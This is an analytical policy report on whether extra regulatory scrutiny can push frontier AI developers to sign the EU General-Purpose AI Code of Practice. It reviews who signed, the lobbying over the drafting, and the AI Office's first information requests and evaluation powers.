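# Administrative friction as a way to enforce frontier AI safety commitments

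## What administrative friction is and how it could influence AI developers

Administrative friction is the burden that a regulator's questions, reporting requirements, inspections and reviews place on a firm through lost time, expense, delay and exposure, apart from any fine. All regulation produces some of it. It becomes an enforcement tool when a regulator imposes more of it on firms outside a safety regime than on firms inside. A safety regime here means a set of commitments on matters such as testing, security and reporting.

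A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, can then either join the regime and accept its duties, or stay out, do things its own way, and answer more questions. The European Union has set out this choice for its Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that gives model providers one accepted way to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, providers that do not adhere to it may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The difference in scrutiny is the gap between the friction a firm meets outside a regime and inside it.

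Developers can legally stay out of the commitments without being fined. The method therefore works only if extra questions can influence companies with billions in revenue, which is far from obvious.

### Kinds of friction and what they cost

An information request is a regulator's formal demand that a firm answer questions or hand over documents. The obvious burden is staff and legal time. When EU competition officials sent one to the chip designer Qualcomm, the company put the cost of answering at €3 million or more, plus thousands of hours of work by fifty employees and sixteen outside consultants, according to Legal Era's *Qualcomm loses suit against EU Antitrust Regulator's Data demand*. Qualcomm was trying to get the request struck down, so it had reason to estimate high, but a US survey found similar costs. American antitrust agencies send a "second request", a very large demand for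 documents, when they have concerns about a proposed merger. In an antitrust lawyers' newsletter, *Threshold Summer 2014 Issue* (2014), Peter Broberg and Andrew Dick reported that firms spent an average of $4.3 million on each of 17 such requests.

The answers also stay in the regulator's files. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi (2026) explained in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that such demands help the government gather evidence before possible litigation. A company's lawyers therefore have to review every draft answer as possible evidence in court. Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, on the same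 day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

Periodic reports are due on a schedule, and each one usually costs less than a second request, the demand for more information that US regulators can make when reviewing a merger. The signature requirement makes these reports burdensome. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, FTC settlement orders require a senior officer to sign compliance reports under penalty of perjury, so companies do legal review and internal audit work first, and the agency can ask for further reports at any time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *HSR New Rule Practitioner Survey Synopsis* gives a sense of what routine paperwork costs. It covers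 the standard form that US companies file before a merger, and reports that after a rule change the average cost per filing rose from $79,569 to $155,000, while the time spent by a company's own staff rose from about 30 hours to 100. The Chamber is a business lobby that dislikes the rule, but even its figure is a small fraction of the cost of a second request.

Inspections and model evaluations check the regulated thing directly, by walking a factory floor or running tests on an AI model, instead of relying only on documents. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains the AI Office's evaluation powers under the AI Act. The Office, which is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, can evaluate a model when documents do not give it enough information, or when its scientific panel issues an alert about systemic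 risk (the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models). It can appoint independent experts and request access through a software interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026, along with the power to restrict a model's access to the market. The main burden for a developer is disclosure, because rivals would most like to see its code and training methods, and each outsider with access is another way for them to leak.

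Slower approvals delay something the firm wants to do. The best data again come from merger control. Applied Antitrust (2025) reports that the average US investigation took 7.1 months in 2011–2012 and 11.6 months in 2021–2022. Part of the later increase came from wider second requests, which took firms longer to answer, so one kind of friction can produce another. The AI Act does not require a licence before a model's launch, but a launch may still be delayed if the developer waits for an evaluation to finish or if the staff who would have shipped the product are busy elsewhere. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend in June 2026 to argue against a US export control.

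### Joining, complying and informing

A regulator may send a developer more questions to get it to join the regime, to get it to comply with safety duties, or to obtain new information. People confuse these aims and often use evidence for one as evidence for another.

A developer joins a commitment through a public act, such as signing it, and complies through its conduct, such as running a test it would have skipped or holding back a model it would have released. A developer whose existing practice already matches the text can sign without changing anything, and one that refuses to sign can still run all the same tests. A developer can also teach the regulator a great deal by answering every question fully and truthfully, without changing what it does.

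The European Commission expects to ask non-signatories more questions because the AI Office will know less about how they are meeting their obligations. Any pressure to sign is officially a by-product, but Christoph points out that the AI Office creates a tangible incentive to sign if it visibly enforces this difference in treatment.

The official reason for a request matters in court. Qualcomm argued that a request from the European Commission was disproportionately costly and slow to answer. The EU's General Court weighed the workload against the needs of the investigation and sided with the Commission, according to an account on Mondaq. If a regulator sent a request only to make life outside a regime unpleasant, no investigative need would justify the workload. An EU regulator therefore can't add friction this way unless it has questions worth asking.

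The aims can also conflict. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of the economics of enforcement, describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which heavy penalties for a violation stop firms from reporting it, so fewer faults get repaired. Similarly, if each candid answer from an AI developer brings ten more questions, the developer could learn to answer narrowly. In an earlier model by Heyes, more frequent inspections lead firms to invest in being hard to inspect, while more thorough inspections lead them to make their operations more transparent. If this carries over to AI, a regulator that wants information should prefer one thorough evaluation to a stream of questionnaires, even if the questionnaires are more annoying.

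### When joining pays

The usual starting point in this literature, which Heyes traces to the economist Gary Becker, treats a fine like any other business expense. A firm complies if and only if the cost of compliance is no greater than the expected penalty, which is the probability of an inspection multiplied by the fine. The same reasoning extends to joining a regime. A firm joins when the cost of joining is at most the friction it avoids, plus the fall in its expected fines, plus its gains in reputation and legal certainty:

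*C* ≤ *S* + *P* + *G*

*C* is the cost of the staff, tests and restrictions that the firm would not have taken on without joining. *S* is the friction avoided, which is the difference in scrutiny expressed in money. *P* is the expected fine outside the regime minus the expected fine inside. *G* covers reputation and legal certainty. Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission has promised Code signatories a "reduced administrative burden", which falls under *S*, and more legal certainty, which falls under *G*.

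Asking members and outsiders the same ten extra questions leaves *S* unchanged and gives nobody a reason to join. *C* may also be smaller than it looks, because outsiders can still have legal duties. A provider that declines the EU Code must comply with the AI Act by other means and explain how, so its cost of signing is only the difference between complying through the Code and complying its own way. The firms with the lowest *C* join first, and they are likely to be the ones already doing most of what the regime requires, so many firms can join with very little change in conduct.

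To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer that stays out receives ten extra information requests a year and each costs €300,000 to answer. Joining would then avoid €3 million of friction a year. Now suppose staying out also delays one product launch by a week, and the product will earn €1 billion a year. The delay defers a week's revenue, about €19 million, which is more than six times the cost of answering the requests.

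A week's delay may cost the developer less than the week's revenue, though, because only part of revenue is profit and some sales may just be deferred. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 as 11 per cent. At that margin, the lost week would cost about €2 million in profit, which is less than the cost of the paperwork. The real figure is probably between the lost profit and the lost revenue, because salaries and the bill for training the model do not stop during a delay. The delay costs more than the ten requests after about one day if all the revenue counts, and after about ten days if only the margin does. Whether the developer can recover the money later depends on the competition. If a rival's model will make the product obsolete on a fixed date regardless of the delay, the developer cannot make up a week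 of sales lost at the start.

So delay can matter more than paperwork, and the monetary cost of paperwork matters little to the largest developers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company takes in the cost of an average second request, $4.3 million, in a little over half an hour. The same cost would matter more to a smaller developer. For the large ones, the attention of particular executives and engineers is scarcer than money, but the rule can include it only if someone puts a price on it.

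The rule also assumes that firms decide by calculating their own interests. Heyes cites work by the economist Bruno Frey on "motivational crowding-out", in which people become less willing to do something voluntarily the harder someone pushes them. A developer that would have joined out of conviction may resist if joining starts to look like giving in to pressure.

### Why a regulator might prefer friction to fines

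Fines are slow, and courts can undo them. The European Commission fined Qualcomm €997 million in January 2018 over exclusivity payments to Apple, but the General Court annulled the decision in full in June 2022 (Clifford Chance, *EU General Court annulled the EC's decision imposing a near-billion euro fine*, 2022). Regulators must also prove a breach before they can fine a firm, whereas they need only a relevant question to request information. The law caps penalties in many places, and Heyes notes that a very large, rarely used fine can look capricious even where the law allows it. Firms also challenge regulators in court. William Reilly, as head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, said that four out of five of his decisions ended up there. In a model by Nowell and Shogren that Heyes reviews, a higher fine can even increase illegal dumping, because it makes firms spend more on contesting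 enforcement. The AI Act allows large fines, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent company, is more than €9 billion. Under the Act, friction is therefore attractive mainly because it can start quickly.

Administrative friction still depends partly on fines. When Qualcomm refused to answer part of the Commission's request for information, the Commission issued a binding decision backed by a penalty of €580,000 for each day of delay, according to Stibbe's *Qualcomm loses General Court battle over request for information*. Qualcomm also challenged that decision, and did not finally lose until January 2021. Friction takes up the regulator's staff time as well, since someone has to read the answers, and Christoph considers the AI Office badly short of staff for its mandate. Friction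 can be unfair too, because it begins before anyone has shown that a firm did something wrong and so can burden a careful developer as much as a careless one.

### Four questions for every case

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. A burden becomes just a cost of doing business when a firm bears it without changing the conduct the burden was meant to change.

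Most of the evidence on AI dates from August 2026 or later; the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on the 24th of that month, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Older US programmes, among them pollution control, where agencies have inspected repeat violators more often, have a much longer record. The same four questions apply to all of them:

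1. Did firms join, and would they have joined without the difference in scrutiny?
2. Did their conduct change, as measured by something other than their own membership or paperwork?
3. Did the regulator stay independent, and in particular did it go on checking the firms it had rewarded with lighter treatment?
4. Or did firms simply pay the cost and carry on?

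## The EU Code of Practice: sign, or expect more questions

Since 2 August 2025, every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union has had the same legal duties, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build products on its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the calculations used to measure the size of a training run. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties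 unless their models carry systemic risk.

The Code of Practice is one optional way to show compliance with these duties. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. A provider that prefers its own methods has to convince the Commission that they are adequate. A frontier developer that refuses the Code is therefore still bound by the Act's safety duties, and the Commission has tried to make the Code the easier way to prove compliance.

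### What a signature changes

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code, set out the incentive in three paragraphs. Under paragraph 94, the Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on monitoring whether they adhere to the Code, so they know in advance what officials will check. The Commission also promises them "increased trust". A firm that opts out of a chapter loses the easier route to showing compliance on the matters that chapter covers.

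Under paragraph 95, firms that don't sign the Code have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the firm's measures with those in the Code. A company that rejects the Code may therefore still have to go through it line by line. The extra requests for information and model access can come at any point in a model's life and may cover later changes to the model.

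Under paragraph 96, the Commission may, depending on the circumstances, count the Code commitments a provider has carried out as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine.

In the joining rule, paragraphs 94 and 95 increase *S* (the friction avoided), paragraph 96 increases *P* (the saving in expected fines), and the promise of trust adds to *G*. The Commission doesn't quantify any of these, so a developer can't tell how many more requests a non-signatory should expect or how much a signatory might save on a fine. The word "may" also doesn't commit the Commission to anything. A developer applying the rule in July 2025 had to guess how an office that had never sent a formal request would behave.

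The offer was more generous in the first year. The European Commission said that until August 2026 it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The AI Office would also work closely with them in particular, so that their models could reach the EU market without delay. The law firm William Fry argued in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this could create a two-tier system in which firms outside the Code faced immediate legal risk, and it questioned whether the Code was really voluntary.

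Before 2 August 2026, the Commission could not fine any developer or take other enforcement action, whether or not the developer had signed. The gap between signatories and non-signatories was therefore smaller than it appears. The help with launches was probably the more valuable part of the offer, since a large developer can lose more from delay than from paperwork.

Signing could also attract attention. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from early 2025, considers that firms might deliberately stay out because they expect the AI Office to start with companies that broke their commitments. Their expectation is plausible because a signatory's commitments are public and specific, whereas officials have to work out a non-signatory's methods before they can find fault with them.

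### Penalty or missing information

The European Commission maintains that the AI Office asks non-signatories more questions only because it knows less about them. If so, a non-signatory that volunteers everything a signatory would hand over should get few additional questions, and a signatory with thin reports should get many. If the AI Office kept sending requests after a non-signatory had answered them properly, or asked for information it already had, the scrutiny would look much more like a penalty for not signing.

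There is little evidence on this yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more details about safety incidents. That fits the Commission's explanation, because the incidents gave it something new to find out. A better test would be how it treats a company that hasn't signed but has excellent documentation.

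The answer affects how strong the incentive can be. If missing information is the only reason for extra requests, a developer can reduce *S* without signing by documenting its work well. It would still have to do the gap analysis and explain an unfamiliar method to officials. Even that difference between signing and not signing is smaller than it looks, because the European Commission says in paragraph 102 that the AI Office expects proactive reporting from every provider of a model with systemic risk, signatory or not. The Qualcomm ruling also limits how much the Commission could add to the burden.

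Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, expect a heavier burden. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works on AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit. They point out that a non-signatory needs a lot of evidence to show that its alternative meets the Act's requirements as effectively as the Code. The burden could be that heavy for a small provider, but it seems unlikely to determine whether a company with Meta's legal department signs.

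### Less than a presumption of conformity

A signatory also gets less legal protection than people sometimes assume. EU product law often gives firms a presumption of conformity. If a product follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, the authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. An authority that disagrees has to rebut the presumption.

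*The AI Act's GPAI Code* treats adherence to the Code as giving a presumption of conformity. The European Commission contradicts this in paragraph 100 of its later guidelines, which says that harmonised standards give that presumption but a code of practice does not. Adherence is a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still conclude that a signatory has broken the Act.

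The Code is also temporary. It applies only until harmonised standards exist, and a company that never signed could follow those standards and get the stronger protection. A developer that dislikes the Code can therefore decline to sign and accept a few years of extra scrutiny. But the AI Act lets the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that gives the code "general validity" across the Union. The AI Act does not define that phrase. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* sets out one reading, under which the measures would then apply to every provider, including those that had not signed.

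### Who signed and who refused

The large developers hesitated at first. A day after the code's publication, Google and Meta had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still examining the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, complained that the code imposed a disproportionate burden.

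Three weeks later the Commission published a first list of 26 signatories. It included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). According to TechInformed, most of the biggest AI companies had signed despite their misgivings. Complaints about the burden were evidently a poor predictor of which companies would refuse to sign.

In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named 28 full signatories. By September the Commission named 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Eight little-known signatories were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had been added. The Commission gave no reason for the changes.

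xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It complained of "overreach", TechInformed reported, and it must now show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties. So xAI accepted the chapter written for the most dangerous models and turned down the two that apply to everyone.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, blamed legal uncertainties and said that some measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Press coverage of the refusal, such as ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, mentioned that the company might face more regulatory scrutiny.

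The final wording probably did not decide whether Meta would sign. Nemitz and Oueslati date Meta's announcement that it would not sign to February 2025, months before the final text existed. They add that US companies used refusal to signal support for the Trump administration, which opposes European digital rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes a more conditional position in its investigation *Coded for Privileged Access*. It reports that Meta's top lobbyist said the company would stay out unless the draft changed significantly. On that account, the threat was part of a negotiation, and Meta carried it out when the changes fell short.

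No Chinese developer was on the list in August 2025, April 2026 or September 2026. Chinese companies are not exempt, because the European Commission counts a download as placing a model on the EU market. But a developer that posts its model online for anyone to download, and has few staff or customers in Europe, has less reason to worry about the AI Office, and the threat of more questions has little force if it doesn't expect to answer them.

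### How far friction explains the signatures

Most leading Western developers accepted the offer in the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). But the offer combined lighter paperwork with greater predictability, so we can't tell from the signatures alone which of the two mattered, or whether either did.

The timing counts against friction as the main motive. If firms were signing to avoid extra requests, the pressure should have been greatest around 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce its requests. Between April and September 2026, the list of signatories gained one obscure company and no frontier developer. Meta stayed out, and xAI did not sign the two chapters it had left out. This evidence isn't conclusive, because firms might have signed early when they saw the deadline coming, but it suggests that few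 firms changed their position as enforcement approached.

The AI Office's staff shortage may be part of the reason. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

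A useful comparison is a second EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which covers the marking and labelling of text, images and video made by AI. The European Commission promotes it with the same promise of legal certainty and reduced administrative burden, and by November 2026 it had 266 signatories, including Meta.

Meta is therefore willing to sign EU codes and does not object to the bargain itself. The most likely difference is *C*, the burden of joining. Marking AI-generated images is a narrow technical task, while the code for general-purpose models covers training data, security and the handling of dangerous capabilities. The comparison isn't perfect, because companies signed the second code about a year later, when enforcement was close. Still, it suggests that a difference in scrutiny can tip the decision only when the burden of joining is light.

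xAI's choice points the same way. Signing all three chapters would have spared it the work of proving compliance separately on transparency and copyright, and it took on that work to avoid the commitments. Copyright was the part that industry fought hardest. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared" to their resistance on copyright. Copyright can't fully explain Meta's refusal, though, since Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

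Many signatories probably had to change little to join because they already did much of what the Code asks. Even a weak incentive would be enough to get such a company to sign. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work lined up with the Code. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* also notes that many leading companies already went beyond minimum expectations on documentation, testing and outside audits.

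This makes it hard to count signatures as a safety gain. To show a gain, a researcher would need to find tests or safeguards that a developer added because of the Code, and a company's own account of how its existing work matches the text can't provide that evidence. The AI Office has the same difficulty. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups and researchers warned that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

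Reputation best explains why the smallest signatories signed. The AI Office was unlikely to spend its scarce evaluators on little-known firms, so they had almost no friction to avoid, but they still benefited from appearing on an official list beside Google and OpenAI. Large developers had reputational reasons both to sign, which could reassure European customers, and to refuse, which could please Washington.

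Meta has kept releasing models without signing the Code. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it presents as a match for ChatGPT and Claude. This was the company's third such claim of the year, after models in April and September, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. Meta's release schedule shows no sign that any extra scrutiny was slowing it down. Constantin also notes that Meta had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A genuinely open release can reduce the documentation a provider owes the AI Office, unless the model carries systemic risk.

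### The dispute over the drafting

A regulator that wants more companies to sign a code can put more burdens on those that don't, or make the code easier to sign. In the first half of 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers were still more than a year away, so it had little to threaten companies with. Critics say it let them soften the text instead.

Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants were invited to comment. The most detailed criticism of the process is an investigation by two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which draws on insider interviews and leaked lobby papers. Model providers had their own workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen of the reported invitees, nearly half, were US companies. Some 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to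 the investigators' sources, never received the minutes.

In the general meetings, participants could submit questions beforehand and vote for other people's, but they couldn't unmute themselves. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. One participant said officials told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. Nemitz and Oueslati also alleged in June 2025 that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

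The critics also object to the consultants who supported the AI Office during the drafting. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying corporate members. Euronews (2025) reported that the campaigners took this to the EU Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. This is the weakest part of their case, because the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments, and a professor of public management whom Corporate Europe Observatory consulted said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

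The evidence that lobbying changed the text is stronger. Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" out of the risks that providers must assess, and the third draft did so. It also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of datasets bought from others with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. STM, an association of academic publishers, complained that the draft no longer required providers to disclose whether they respect authors' refusals to let AI companies use their work.

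This doesn't prove that the companies' requests caused the changes. The companies also argued that the earlier drafts went beyond the AI Act, and independent drafters might have accepted that argument on its merits. But the identical wording, followed by the requested result, is still evidence that the requests had an effect.

The Commission denied the charge through its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who said that no one had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only model providers could attend. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence, telling the campaigners that the process could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society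 at all. The companies were unhappy too. Google complained in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers.

The drafting chairs had described their approach a month before the campaigners published, in Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They called themselves independent, said they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible, and invited written comments from all participants. This statement of intent does not address the specific complaints about access.

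The final text weakened some of the drafts' commitments and strengthened others. According to William Fry's comparison, the drafters dropped the check on where third-party datasets come from, which was a real loss for authors and publishers. But providers now have to exclude websites that routinely infringe copyright, where earlier drafts had required only reasonable efforts. The safety chapter also became firmer. It now protects independent evaluators and requires providers to name realistic attackers, such as foreign states or insiders, and show how their security measures address each of them. The co-chairs of the European Parliament's working group on the Act acknowledged the lobbying but thought the result struck a balance, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. The clearest concessions concern copyright and discrimination,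 so the charge of capture is better supported there than for the commitments on catastrophic risk.

The companies got much of their influence from the need for their signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU had made Big Tech signatures the measure of the Code's success, which let providers dilute it by threatening not to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the big companies, and that the drafters therefore had to concede enough to get them to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati propose that the Commission use its power to give the Code general validity, perhaps in a stricter version, whether or not the companies agree. A credible threat to do that would have made refusing to sign a much weaker bargaining tool.

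Signatories have had a regular channel to their supervisor, the AI Office, since then. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others joined a task force, led by the Office, that coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research. It first met in January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). Membership is a further reason to sign, since it lets developers help interpret the rules. It also means that the companies the AI Office is supposed to monitor help it work out what adherence requires. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video and technology, called in its response, *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, for civil society and academics to take part when the Commission updates the Code.

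## The EU AI Office's first information requests to AI developers

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against model providers on 2 August 2026. It first used that power on 24 August, when the AI Office sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. By October the Office was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about specific safety incidents. The Commission had warned that companies that had not signed the Code of Practice could expect more questions than those that had, and these requests are the first evidence of how it chooses whom to question.

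### From dialogue to fines

The lightest measure, a "technical compliance dialogue", has no legal force. Officials and a developer discuss how the developer assesses and reduces risks, and the developer hands over documents voluntarily. In an FAQ titled *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". It expected to hold more of them after August and to use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

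The next measure is an information request under Article 91. The Commission can demand the documents that the Act already requires a provider to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline.

If the documents don't settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators can ask for the model's weights, access to the servers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. The developer then can't use its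 logs to learn what the evaluators tested for, but it also loses a record that would help it notice a leak.

Under *Article 93, EU AI Act*, the Commission can order a developer to comply or to reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can hold a "structured dialogue" first. If the developer of a model with systemic risk then offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks that commitment.

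Fines under Article 101 are the Commission's last enforcement step. Before imposing one, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission doesn't have to follow this order. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The threat of such a delay could give developers some reason to take even an early letter from the AI Office seriously.

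### When a developer does not answer

Under *Article 101* of the Act, the maximum fine for ignoring a request is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to misleading answers, refusals of model access and the other breaches the article covers. Commentators disagree about the penalty, however. Christoph put the ceiling for ignoring a request at 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, well below the ceiling for breaking the Act's main duties. His figures match those in Article 99 for misleading answers to national authorities, so he may have taken them from there.

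For a provider with annual turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is the fixed sum of €15 million, because that is more than 3 per cent of its turnover. A start-up with turnover of €50 million could therefore in theory be fined 30 per cent of that amount for ignoring an information request. The Commission would struggle to defend such a fine, because Article 101 also requires fines to be proportionate.

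A developer that doesn't reply would probably get a second letter before a fine. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can respond to silence with a new request, and that a company risks a fine if it ignores the second request. This resembles EU competition procedure, in which a company can decline to answer a "simple request" without penalty, as long as it doesn't mislead the Commission. The Commission can then issue a binding decision. The AI Office seems to have borrowed the term, since it titled its August letters "Simple request for information". But Article 91 requires a provider to supply what the Commission asks for and makes no exception for a first letter, so a developer that ignored one would depend on the Commission choosing not to penalise it.

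The Commission threatened Qualcomm with a daily penalty, but it may not be able to do the same to AI developers, because Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments only in passing and sets no rate for them. Without a daily charge, a developer has less reason to answer an awkward question quickly.

Developers can have their lawyers reply, but they remain fully responsible if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The law firm WSGR therefore advises developers to decide in advance who will be in charge of each request, and to have every answer reviewed by lawyers and checked for accuracy. It also advises them to work out which of their models the rules already cover, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

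### Informal talks before August 2026

For the first seven months of 2026, the AI Office could not enforce its requests to AI developers. This limit became obvious in the spring, when Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. European officials wanted to examine the model too. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already tested Mythos directly.

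In May, by contrast, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, made the offer in writing. In the same period, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice.

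Competition explains OpenAI's offer better than regulatory pressure does. OpenAI had a chance to look more cooperative than a rival, and it made the offer three months before anyone could have compelled it to. A regulator can't rely on this motive, because it lasts only as long as the rival is in trouble.

The talks with Anthropic are a better test of the threat of formal powers. Regnier warned that once those powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it. Anthropic later offered ENISA access, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The approaching deadline may have prompted the offer, but Anthropic was also under public pressure from politicians, and ENISA would be a natural partner for any company that wanted to help Europe defend its networks. Regnier avoided saying whether the Commission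 had formally asked for access, so it's hard to tell how much Anthropic had been resisting.

### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. One set of questions covered safety and the other covered copyright.

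The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, the extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk concerned their additional safety duties under Article 55. He found the requests less simple than their title suggested. He also described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, so the change in tone was noticeable to providers.

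The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Many developers had published no summary or one with little detail.

She also said that some advanced developers had not received the safety questions because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them over the previous months. She didn't name the developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

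On this account, the Commission used formal requests to get information it had failed to get informally. That is a sensible use of scarce staff, and it gives developers a reason to talk early. The drawback is that informal conversations lack the conditions Article 91 attaches to a formal request, which must state its purpose and deadline and exposes the developer to a fine for a misleading answer. If a developer can avoid formal questions by staying on good terms with officials, the public has to trust that the officials are asking hard questions in private. There is no public evidence that they failed to do so, but outsiders would find it difficult to tell, because a regulator that had drifted towards capture would behave in much the same way.

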